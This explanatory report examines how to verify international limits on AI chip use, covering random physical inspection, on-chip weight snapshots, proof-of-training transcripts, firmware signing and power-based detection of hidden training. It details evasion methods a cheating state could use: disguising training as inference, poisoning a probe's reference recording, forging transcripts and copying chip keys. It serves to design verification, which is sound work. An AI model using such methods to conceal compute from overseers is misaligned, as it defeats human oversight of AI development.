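# AI chip checks that can only be done locally, and the case for random physical inspection

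## Why anyone would inspect AI chips

AI chips are specialised processors, most of them in large data centres, that companies use to build and run advanced AI models. A government that limits what its companies may do with these chips, or a group of states that agree on limits by treaty, needs a way to check whether everyone complies. Some of the evidence is available from a distance, but some may exist only inside the chips. One proposal for obtaining the latter is to send inspectors to examine a small number of chips, picked at random. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a design for such a system (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind published in 2022). *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, returned to random inspection but attached a condition.

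Chips attract this attention because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. Chips are physical objects that someone can count, and most of the advanced ones come from one company. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

Political interest in such checks grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has since recommended that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Governments are already making promises about AI faster than they are developing ways to check them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge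 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that neither government had explained how that understanding would work in practice.

### Chips, weights and training

A modern AI model is mainly a long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training is the search for good weights. The chips take a batch of data, compute the model's output, measure how far off it is, and work out what small change to each weight would reduce the error. They then apply the changes and repeat the process. According to Shavit, a large run uses hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months and makes thousands or millions of these updates. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second.

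Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to compute answers for users. Fine-tuning comes between training and inference, and is a further, usually much shorter round of training that shapes the model's behaviour. The same chips can do all three.

Fast connections between chips matter almost as much as the speed of each chip, because the weights of a large model do not fit into a single chip's memory. Developers split the weights into pieces, called shards, and put one on each chip. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips trained one model, with each copy of its weights spread over a group of 128. The chips update their shards after every training step, so each chip always holds a current piece of the model. This is why a weight snapshot, a record of one chip's memory at a random moment, could tie that chip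 to a particular training run, as Shavit proposes.

### Firmware, hashes and signatures

Firmware is the built-in software that operates a chip's hardware. It runs underneath whatever program the user has loaded, so it can interrupt that program and read the memory. A manufacturer can also design a chip to run only firmware that the manufacturer has approved. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics processors.

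A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed procedure computes from data of any length. The same data always give the same string, and it is practically impossible to find different data that give that string. A company can therefore give a regulator the hash of a training record today and keep the record secret. If the regulator asks to see the record a year later, it can recompute the hash, and a match shows that the company has not changed the record since. Harack and colleagues call a string used this way a commitment.

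A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer, which may be a chip, keeps the private key, and anyone may hold the public key. A recipient can use the public key to confirm that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it. The H100 has such a private key in its hardware. A signature does not prove that the message is true, and someone who has copied the key out of the chip can sign a false report that will pass the signature check.

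### Prover and verifier

In the literature, the prover holds the chips and wants to show that it follows the rules, and the verifier checks whether it does. Domestically, the prover is usually a company and the verifier a regulator, who can demand records and threaten penalties. Internationally, the prover may be a state, and the verifier another state or an international body. States may well play both roles at once, each demonstrating its own compliance while checking the others'. There is some precedent for inspections between rivals. Shavit recalls that under the START nuclear arms treaties, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

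Shavit assumes a prover that might gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This excludes a state that openly abandons the agreement, but the design is meant to withstand highly skilled cheating, even by a government's own hackers.

The verifier usually has to check a negative claim, that no forbidden training run took place. This is much harder to prove than a capability, which a state can demonstrate. Harack and colleagues see a partial remedy in the fact that computing power is finite. The more of its chips' activity a prover can account for, the less computing power is left for anything undeclared. This assumes that the verifier knows about all the chips. The prover also has secrets to protect, including its models, its training data and perhaps the locations of military chips, so it will resist any check that reveals more than the agreement needs.

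Experts disagree widely about what hardware could do between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that estimates for a hardware-based system ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

### What a building shows from outside

An outsider can learn a good deal about a data centre without entering it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research organisation does this with satellite images, building permits and company statements. Cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation help identify a building as a data centre. The researchers use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. They then combine that estimate with what they know about the owner's chips to work out roughly how many there are. Where they had another figure to compare, their cooling model's estimates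 were between 77% and 118% of it.

For a Google site in Nebraska, the method gives 237 megawatts and computing capacity equal to about 199,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the site's user, but marks this as "speculative".

Even a perfect count would not show what the hardware is used for. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data. Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, given a different configuration and more time. The rules Shavit has in mind concern things that cannot be seen from outside a data center, such as the total computation spent on a model, whether its training data include code for cyberattacks, how much of the training used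 reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and how well the finished model scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

Electricity use reveals a little more. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power demand rises and falls together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which made a data centre's consumption swing by tens of megawatts, but says an operator could probably disguise such swings using few extra resources. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) are more optimistic in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In their simulations, a meter on a facility's power supply could distinguish training from inference, and hiding training from it took substantial extra resources. But the meter detects a regular cycle of computing and communicating, which other work can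 also produce, and somebody has to install it at the site and protect it from the operator.

The value of such a signal depends on the rule being checked. If a state has declared that a site does only inference, signs of training there would be serious evidence that the declaration is false. If the state may train models but not on certain data, the same signs would not be evidence of a violation.

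Spies and hackers may find out more than satellites do. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rely on them, because security practices change and a state that reveals what it knows may also reveal how it found out. They give intelligence a supporting role in catching false or incomplete declarations. The verifier needs the prover's cooperation to learn what the chips computed.

### From inspectors to random inspection

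One form of cooperation is to admit inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but lists heavy labour and the lack of continuous monitoring as drawbacks. That rating is fair for a visit in which inspectors look at the building, count the chips and see how they are connected. Establishing what a chip was computing last month is harder. Shavit's design needs logging features that were still speculative when Harack and colleagues wrote, so they did not discuss the scheme at length, although they name it as the main inspiration for much of their own work.

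Their worry about inspectors is scale, more than secrecy. A person walking through a data centre sees the layout, the inventory and the cabling, and is unlikely to pick up anything very sensitive by eye and ear. But the world already has millions of AI chips, and inspecting all of them in detail at short intervals would be infeasible. Harack and colleagues therefore reserve inspectors for three jobs:

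- confirming that all the hardware in a data centre complies with the agreement;
- re-inspecting small portions of that hardware, either after the prover has carried out maintenance or when the verifier demands to see a particular site (a challenge inspection, in the language of arms control);
- inspecting at random, on the presumption that some checks of chip activity "can only be done locally".

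They consider all of this feasible with a reasonable number of inspectors, and cite Shavit for the numbers. The presumption that the checks can only be done locally, the condition mentioned at the outset, matters a great deal. They think other equipment, such as devices that record commitments to the data passing through a network, might let a verifier check computations without repeated visits to the chips.

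Shavit gives a different argument for inspections. Ideally, the chips would report their own logs over a network and nobody would have to visit them. But the prover has the chips, and hardware security specialists generally accept that an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections. Most such attacks, however, damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from an inspector. So the verifier picks chips at random and either sends an inspector or has the prover ship them to a neutral site. The inspector confirms the serial number, which also shows that the prover has not secretly sold the chip, then reads the log and looks for signs of tampering. The verifier needs to check only a fraction of the chips, depending on the size of the training run, because a large run uses many chips and any one of them is enough to expose it.

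Other designs, such as the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), call for continuous on-site verification of how the chips at declared sites are working. Random inspection would probably be cheaper and less intrusive, but it requires more careful reasoning, because the verifier draws a conclusion about all the chips after inspecting only a few.

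Shavit describes that reasoning as a chain of guarantees. The chain has seven premises once we add the condition from Harack and colleagues and make deterrence an aim alongside detection. If all seven hold, a modest number of inspectors could catch or deter large violations.

1. A verifier can observe some facts about a chip's activity only at the chip.
2. Remote reports of those facts depend on hardware that the prover holds, and may have altered.
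3. Checks placed elsewhere, for instance on network cables or power lines, do not fully replace checks at the chip.
4. Interference with a chip, or a violation that ran on it, leaves traces that an inspector can find.
5. The verifier knows which chips exist. A random draw from an incomplete list can never pick a chip that is missing from it.
6. A large violation uses so many chips that a small random sample will very probably contain at least one of them.
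7. A prover who expects the verifier to catch a violation complies.

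## What makes a check local, and which checks qualify

The first premise depends on there being facts that a verifier can observe only at the chip. Harack and colleagues pointed to one example, Shavit's logging proposal. Whether there are others depends on which of three arrangements "local" refers to.

In an on-chip check, the chip's own hardware or firmware counts operations, reads a temperature sensor or copies part of the memory. The result can then be sent anywhere. In an on-site check, either equipment in the building measures the chip from outside, for example with a current probe clamped around a power cable, or a person visits to inspect it. A probe works continuously once installed, but an inspector has to return for every new look.

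The case for random inspection depends on facts that only a visitor can confirm. If a chip can measure something locally and send a credible report to an office in another country, nobody has to travel to check it.

### Three reasons for checking on the spot

Some evidence exists only on the chip. Each training step overwrites the weights in the chip's memory, so earlier weights can't be read later unless the chip saves a snapshot of the kind Shavit proposes. An inspector can collect that snapshot, but there are other ways to collect it.

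Other evidence could in principle leave the site, but in practice it has to stay because there is too much of it to send or it is too sensitive to share. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one full copy from each of 100,000 chips would total 8 million gigabytes. The memory of a chip used for training also contains part of a model that may be very valuable. Hashes help with both problems, but only if the prover keeps the original data and later lets a person or trusted program check it against the hashes.

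Air gaps are harder to get around. An air-gapped site has no connection to outside networks, so a chip there cannot answer a message from a distant server. Files go in and out by courier. Harack and colleagues think it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify such a site.

The third reason for a check to be local is that the verifier may have no reason to trust the evidence it receives. A photograph of an unbroken seal is small and contains no secrets, but if the prover's staff take it, they can photograph a different seal. Hashing the photograph would not prevent this, because a hash only shows whether the photograph was changed afterwards. A camera belonging to the verifier would help, but it could not send photographs from a site that allows no outgoing signals. Each of the three reasons can apply without the others, and each needs its own remedy.

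A check may also be local only because the remote version is not ready. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing security cameras to establish where chips are, whereas remote location reports probably need chips that protect their secret keys better. The paper's general view is that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Such checks may stop being local as the hardware improves.

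### Sorting the candidates

The table sorts ten things a verifier might want to know. "Local, reportable" means that the chip or on-site equipment produces the evidence and can send it out.

| Fact to check | Type of check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and size of a facility | Remote | Buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat are detectable from outside |
| Total power use | Remote for an estimate; local, reportable for a reading | Cooling capacity gives a rough figure; an exact one needs a meter on the supply |
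| Chip location | Local, reportable | The chip has to answer a timed message with its own key |
| Firmware version | Local, reportable | The chip signs a report, which is credible only if its key is safe |
| Memory contents | Local, reportable as a hash | They exist only in the chip until something copies them, and are too large and secret to send whole |
| Type of workload | Local, reportable | The signs are in the chip's readings or its power supply; somebody must install and protect any outside sensor |
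| Match between a serial number and the physical chip | Needs a person | The prover can report a genuine number for a different object |
| Cabling between chips | Needs a person | The prover's software can describe connections that differ from the real ones |
| Hidden transmitters | Needs a person | To show that there are none, somebody has to search |
| Signs of tampering | Needs a person, with sensors between visits | The prover can send evidence of some other, intact seal or chip |

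Several of these checks could be classified differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, but a small or well-disguised site might still need a visit. A chip with a secret key can prove remotely that it holds the key, but not that the key is inside the physical chip with a particular number printed on its lid.

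Cabling matters because it limits what a group of chips can do together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes, for example, letting 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves while giving the group only a very slow connection to everything else. That connection would be fast enough for the text that users send and receive, but too slow for the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. The verifier would need physical access to make sure there was no other cable, but would not need to see any code.

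Hidden transmitters are hard to rule out. According to Harack and colleagues, the prover would have to show that no hardware in the building can send signals out and that nobody could bring such hardware in later. Even an honest prover could not prove this by sending a message. Miniaturisation makes the problem harder every year, and they mention small drones as one way to get a device inside.

Inspectors can rely partly on sensors to detect tampering. Harack and colleagues describe overlapping sensors, including infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers, that would detect a break-in without picking up what the chips are computing. Both sides would have to be present when the sensors are installed.

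### Guessing the workload from power data

The evidence has changed most for the type of workload. In 2025 Harack and colleagues wrote that fine-grained power data from inside a data centre could not reliably show what kinds of work the equipment was doing, even if the operator hid nothing. As late as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Several experiments have appeared since then, differing mainly in where they place the sensor.

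Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chip's own readings to distinguish training from other work. They recorded nine quantities once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds it had not been trained on. Such readings are easy to transmit, but an operator who controls the machine can invent them or replay old ones, so the results assume hardware that prevents this.

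A sensor outside the chip avoids that assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From the current alone, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training stands out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the weights.

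They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. Their improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even though it had not been trained on the particular disguise. The fourth disguise was to train only a small set of added weights and mix these updates into ordinary inference. The detector caught this 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% after they added a rule to detect the dip. All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

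*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that does not require the verifier to anticipate disguises. A probe records the chip's supply current while it does the work the operator has declared, and software then flags anything that looks different. On one H200, this flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That false alarm rate is low for one chip, but across 100,000 chips it would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine signals from many chips before sending anyone to investigate.

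The weak point is the reference recording, because it comes from the operator's own chip. If the operator secretly runs training during it, training becomes part of the software's baseline for normal activity. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, a minute and a half in all, to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. One form of hidden training then went completely undetected. The monitor still detected undisguised training and raised no alarms on declared work, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. The probe can run daily without an inspector, but someone has to verify what the chip is running during the first recording.

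The raw data may also have to stay in the building to protect secrets. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that power readings taken a thousand times a second can leak the data a chip is processing, even when the chip encrypts that data against its own operator. Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 readings a second, and Gargiulo and Kulp's took 10 million. A prover could reasonably insist that the analysis happen on site and that only the verdict leave the building.

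For large training runs, a much slower meter on the whole building's incoming cable may be enough, and a check made there is hardly local. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes. The best disguise they found, varying the amount of work in each training step, left 13% of runs undetected after a full day, but in a small-scale test it required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

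However, batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rise and fall in power, and an operator might install them anyway to protect the electricity grid. The verifier would then need a meter on the chips' side of the batteries, possibly inside the racks. The method has also not yet been tested on measurements from a real facility with many chips.

#### How much computing, as opposed to what kind

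Many proposed rules limit the amount of computation, and here power data are much weaker. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much undeclared work a verifier with a perfect power meter could fail to notice. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the number format, the values that the chip multiplies, where the data are stored and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheat can do the declared work as cheaply as possible. The verifier has to allow for the most expensive honest way of doing it, and the cheat spends the difference on hidden work:

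hidden operations ≤ [(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] ÷ *r*<sub>hidden</sub>

Here *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy a declared operation can use, and *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least a hidden one can use. The spare overhead energy is what the operator can save on idle power and similar uses without the verifier knowing. On Nvidia's A100 chips, with the declared work in a 16-bit number format, the three values were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules. Each declared operation can therefore free enough energy for about two hidden ones.

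The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. With both limits in place, a cautious upper bound on hidden work is 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in the period in its declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster 8-bit format. In an actual trial, the hidden work equaled 0.41 of the chip's capacity, and the total energy used was the same as in an honest run.

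The verifier could repeat the declared work on its own chips to estimate how much energy it should have used. That would lower the bound to about 0.34, but only if the verifier also knew the clock speed of the prover's chips, because voltage varies with clock speed. Without a sensor on site, the bound stays at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might be able to measure the clock speed, but no such method is ready for use.

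Harack and colleagues' assessment of power data is therefore out of date on one question, whether a single chip is training a model. It is still about right on the amount of computing, and measuring that better depends on putting more equipment in the building.

### A firmware report signed by the chip

A chip can measure which firmware it is running and sign the result. The verifier can check the signature remotely and, as Harack and colleagues point out, does not need to know where the chip is. At first sight, then, this check does not seem to require a visit.

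That changes if the prover has copied the key or altered the circuits around it. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the relevant protections on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The report alone is therefore weak evidence when the prover has a state's resources.

An inspector cannot fully verify an advanced chip either, because there is no known way to examine its tens of billions of transistors without destroying it. Taking one chip apart does not verify the others, because there is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical. An inspector on a later visit may find damage from an attack, but cannot certify that the circuits were trustworthy to begin with. People therefore seem most useful before the chip sends its first report. Harack and colleagues suggest that jointly supervising the supply chain and having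 inspectors present at installation could support the assumption that the prover has not copied the keys.

### The sealed container

Military AI hardware raises a different difficulty. Its location may be what the prover most needs to hide, because an enemy who knows where the chips are can attack them. As a speculative solution, Harack and colleagues suggest putting the data centre inside a standard shipping container.

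The prover would first take the container to a facility that both sides have checked. Inspectors and engineers from each side would establish what hardware is inside and how it is connected, and would start sensors that can register any later interference. The prover could then move the container wherever it liked. The chips and sensors would keep sending signed data through the prover's network, which would disguise where the messages came from, so the verifier would know much about the state of the chips without learning their location. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the prover would have to bring the container back for another inspection.

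The sensors could still reveal where the containers are. The verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and record exactly when each container's sensors register it. A few such events in different places would be enough to locate every container. Shielding, less precise sensors, and software that keeps the raw readings from the verifier would each reduce the risk, but less precise sensors may also be worse at detecting a break-in.

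Repairs are also a problem, because AI chips fail often and nobody may open the container elsewhere, so the prover has to bring it in or put up with dead chips. Armed forces may also refuse to have their computations recorded in detail, wherever the hardware is. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could use containers only for inference and keep the development of new models at large sites with known locations, which would simplify the verifier's checks.

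An inspector cannot arrive unannounced at an unknown place, so random inspection would have to take another form here. The verifier could pick a container at random and order the prover to bring it in, much as Shavit would allow the prover to ship selected chips to a neutral site. But the prover would be alone with the hardware for the whole journey, and the verifier would have to rely on the seals and sensors to detect any tampering.

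### What only a visit can establish

Few facts are strictly local, meaning that someone has to go to the site to check them. A person has to match identifiers to physical objects, trace the cables, search for equipment that should not be there, and examine seals and hardware for signs of tampering. Sensors can take over part of this work, but only after people have installed them and confirmed the initial state, and people have to return after a repair or a gap in the record.

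All of these facts concern the condition of the hardware, not what a chip has computed. The contents of memory, the firmware version and the type of workload all originate on site, but a chip or a sensor can report each of them, in full or as a hash. That includes Shavit's weight snapshots. Air-gapped sites are an exception, because nothing can be reported from them directly. The reference recording for a power probe is nearly another exception, because somebody has to be sure what the chip was running during the recording.

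Taken literally, the first premise correctly describes where evidence about computation originates, but that alone does not make inspectors necessary. They are needed because the verifier cannot trust reports about computation without knowing the condition of the hardware that produced them. The argument for random inspection therefore depends heavily on its second premise, that a prover who has the chips may have altered them.

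## Recording a chip's activity from inside

Shavit's proposed weight snapshot is the only detailed design in which the chip itself keeps a record of past training. The chip takes an occasional snapshot of the weights instead of logging every operation, and the prover must later explain where the recorded weights came from.

### How a chip takes a snapshot

At every clock cycle there is a very small chance that a snapshot begins. It then has four steps:

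1. The firmware interrupts the running program and briefly freezes the chip.
2. The chip sends a copy of the weights in its memory to its host, the ordinary processor that controls it. The host saves the copy in the prover's own storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the same weights, using the AI chip's own processor to keep the cost down.
4. The firmware writes the hash into permanent memory that only it can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash with its private key, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.

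Storing the hash on the chip suits an air-gapped site, where an inspector would read it during a visit. Sending the hash makes the visit unnecessary, as long as the prover has not defeated the firmware or stolen the key. Either way, the prover has to keep the full copy of the weights, because the verifier's later tests need them and nobody can recover them from the hash.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times. If the prover knew that one was due at noon, it could load a harmless model just before and put the real one back afterwards. Shavit also considers letting a trusted server tell the chip when to take a snapshot, which might reduce the number needed. But the message would reach the chip through the prover's equipment, so the prover could swap the weights before passing the message on.

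Snapshots should also be rare, because in a large run the other chips may have to wait while one is frozen. Shavit's worked example uses an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days. If snapshots occur independently at an average rate of *f* per day, the chance that a chip takes at least one in *t* days is

1 − e<sup>−*ft*</sup>

At Shavit's rate, the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot is 63% after ten days and 95% after thirty. A whole training run leaves far more evidence. Training a model with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take one H100 about 115,000 days at full speed. However many chips share that work, they would save about 11,500 snapshots in total, but the verifier would still have to examine a chip that holds one.

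### From one fragment to a whole run

A snapshot is a list of millions or billions of numbers. The verifier doesn't know the rest of the model, or even how many other pieces there are, but the list is practically unique to one training run. Even if every weight were rounded to a single bit, there would be far more than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible lists. The training data, their order, the settings of the run and the random seed that fixed the starting weights almost entirely determine which list appears.

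The prover therefore has to keep a training transcript for every run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the chips used it, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals. When the verifier finds a hash on a chip, the prover must produce the matching snapshot and a transcript that leads to it.

A prover who has broken the rules would risk exposure by handing over the true transcript, which would reveal how much computation the run used and what data went into it, and would give the verifier a finished model to test for dangerous abilities. Shavit would treat a refusal to provide a transcript as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. The remaining option is to forge the transcript of an innocent run that appears to end in the same weights, so the snapshot's value depends on how hard that forgery is.

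A verifier can't tell from a fragment whether it came from a large run or a small one, so even an honest developer would have to keep transcripts of its small experiments too, at least for any chips the verifier might examine.

Few developers would hand such records to a rival government. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have accepted, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The prover first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript's parts. The verifier chooses which parts to test, and the prover loads them into the cluster. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, runs the tests and outputs only "passed" or "failed". It can also check whether the rules were followed, for instance by scoring the final model on an agreed test.

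Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the cluster, because they show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. But Shavit judged them far too inefficient for long stretches of training on models with billions of weights.

### Re-running part of the training

Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original. Shavit's alternative comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which deals with disputes over who owns a model. The developer who trained the model can show a record of the training, which a thief with only the final weights, and perhaps the data, should need a lot of computation to fake.

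The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. It then picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, *k* training steps apart. Starting from the earlier checkpoint, it repeats those steps with the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint:

‖*W*<sub>*i*+*k*</sub> − *W*′<sub>*i*+*k*</sub>‖ < *ε*

Here *W* is the recorded set of weights, *W*′ is the recomputed set, the double bars denote the distance between them, and *ε* is the largest distance the verifier will accept. For the segment that contains the snapshot, the cluster also compares the relevant part of the recomputed weights with the snapshot.

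The tolerance is needed because training is not perfectly repeatable. Small hardware-level differences in the arithmetic accumulate, so two runs with the same data and settings drift apart. A tolerance loose enough to pass honest developers also makes forgery somewhat easier. Shorter segments would reduce the drift, but they require more checkpoints, and each checkpoint of a large model may take terabytes of storage.

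Forgers can also take advantage of the verifier re-running only some segments. Suppose a prover takes the history of an innocent run and adds one false segment that jumps to the forbidden model's weights. If the transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs ten at random, it has a 1% chance of testing the false one. The original method used a rule of thumb to choose more suspicious segments, but later researchers found forgeries that evade it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) gives examples of records that pass verification even though they contain at least one weight change that honest training could not produce.

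*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) narrows this gap with tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment, and reserves retraining for a few suspicious ones. It also uses existing checks, such as plotting how far the weights moved in each segment and looking for odd changes in the model's error on data kept out of training. Both of these checks should reveal a crude jump between two unrelated models.

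After retraining a segment, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* also divides the mismatch by the distance the weights moved during that segment, because a difference that is tiny relative to the whole model may be large relative to what the model learned in those few steps. The paper assumes that the verifier can see the full transcript, so rival states would need a confidential version of its methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions another test, which looks for signs that a checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on.

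### A better-informed forger

Ownership disputes are easier than arms control in two respects. A thief doesn't have the true training record, and has no reason to spend more on forging one than it would cost to train a model honestly. A state that has carried out a forbidden training run has the true record, so it needs to change only the incriminating parts. It may also be willing to pay twice the cost of the run to hide it.

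Shavit calls a test that could withstand such an opponent a proof-of-training-transcript. The test is *J*-efficient if the verifier can complete it in time *J*, and *F*-hard if nobody who spends less than time *F* can make a substantially false transcript that passes with more than a set probability. A good test has a small *J* and a very large *F*. Shavit left the search for a provably secure test to later research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be impossible to know that a given transcript is the only feasible one for the observed weights.

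The verifier has some advantages. The prover must commit to a transcript before learning which tests the verifier will use, and the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods. Even an unproven test may deter a prover who cannot tell how likely the test is to catch cheating.

The agreement could also restrict how developers train by requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. The prover could then no longer divide one long run into several short ones, each starting where the last one ended, or claim that a snapshot of a trained model was a set of random starting weights.

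A stronger rule would make the prover commit to its data and settings before training begins, with the chip's firmware logging a hash of them. Nobody knows then what the weights will be at a later snapshot, so the prover cannot design a false history that leads to them. This looks like the most promising of Shavit's defences, but it works only if the data exist before training begins.

A snapshot also covers only part of a model, so a forger might try to invent the rest. Shavit argues that this would probably not make the forgery much easier. The invented layers would need a believable training history, and at every step they would have to give the real fragment inputs that produce the right changes. This argument is an intuition, not a proof, and it assumes the fragment contains weights from more than one layer.

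### What the firmware would have to know

Even a perfect test of transcripts would be useless if the chip had recorded the wrong data. The firmware has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. If it relies on the prover for their location, the prover can direct it to a decoy.

Shavit suggests saving the compiled program along with the snapshot. The verifier could then match the program to its source code, inside a trusted cluster if necessary, and work out where it stored its weights. A more intrusive option is to require a trusted server to approve and sign every program before the chip can run it, much as Apple restricts iPhones to signed apps.

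In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which drew on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) listed this problem among the main unsolved research challenges. They wrote that even with trustworthy system software, someone has to establish what program ran and where the model and data were, although the prover may have disguised them. They also called for tests that detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

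The firmware must also handle programs unrelated to AI. The same chips can run climate models, for example, which have no weights to record and no training transcript. The firmware could save memory and code from every kind of program, to be sorted afterwards. Alternatively, approved compilers, the tools that turn source code into chip instructions, could sign programs that do not train AI models.

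Newer work offers some help from outside the chip. For example, Kimpson's power-supply probe could flag training on a chip whose operator had declared other work. But a check that needs this probe can't rely on the chip's own record alone.

Shavit concluded that until someone solves this problem, some chips would have to be exempt from logging. He also wanted exemptions for education and small-scale research, where the burden would be too great. These exemptions weaken the guarantee considerably, because it covers only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor, and the prover could carry out the forbidden run on the others. Limiting the connections between exempt chips might prevent them from working together on a large model, but inspectors would then have to check the cables.

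### Old chips and compromised chipmakers

Snapshots require a chip that accepts only approved firmware, can prove which version it is running, and lets that firmware interrupt programs and read the chip's memory. If a chip cannot prove its firmware version, Shavit suggests permanently attaching it to a host processor that can. He wrote that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the necessary features. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023, so any scheme that started now would have to deal with a very large number of existing chips.

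If the manufacturer had previously approved firmware without the recording feature, the prover could reinstall that version after the update, so the chip needs protection against rollback. The prover could also delay the update until shortly before an inspection, leaving no record of the preceding months. To prevent this, the chip would have to report the update when it happened.

The manufacturer writes the firmware, so it could take part in the deception by including a hidden way to turn off the logging. A domestic regulator may be able to rule this out, but a foreign government has more reason to worry if the chipmaker is based in the state it is checking. Publishing the design would help outsiders look for backdoors, but they would still need to know that the finished chip matches it, which Baker and colleagues list as another unsolved problem.

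### Progress since 2023

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considered the parts of the scheme separately and gave each a rough feasibility rating and development time:

| Part of the scheme | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Showing that a run began from random weights | High | Under 1 year |
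| Logging weights on the chip | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Proving that a transcript is the true one | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Re-running parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Building a data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

These estimates date from November 2024, so the range for on-chip logging runs from late 2025 to late 2029. They are informed guesses about research and development that assume strong political support. The easy parts are those a developer can do alone. For example, a company could start keeping transcripts immediately, but they would prove little about its other chips.

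The snapshot feature was still speculative when Harack and colleagues wrote about it in 2025, and nobody appears to have published a working prototype since. In February 2026, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues reported in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no built-in protected log. Its firmware is closed to outsiders, and someone who controls the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the chip's activity counters.

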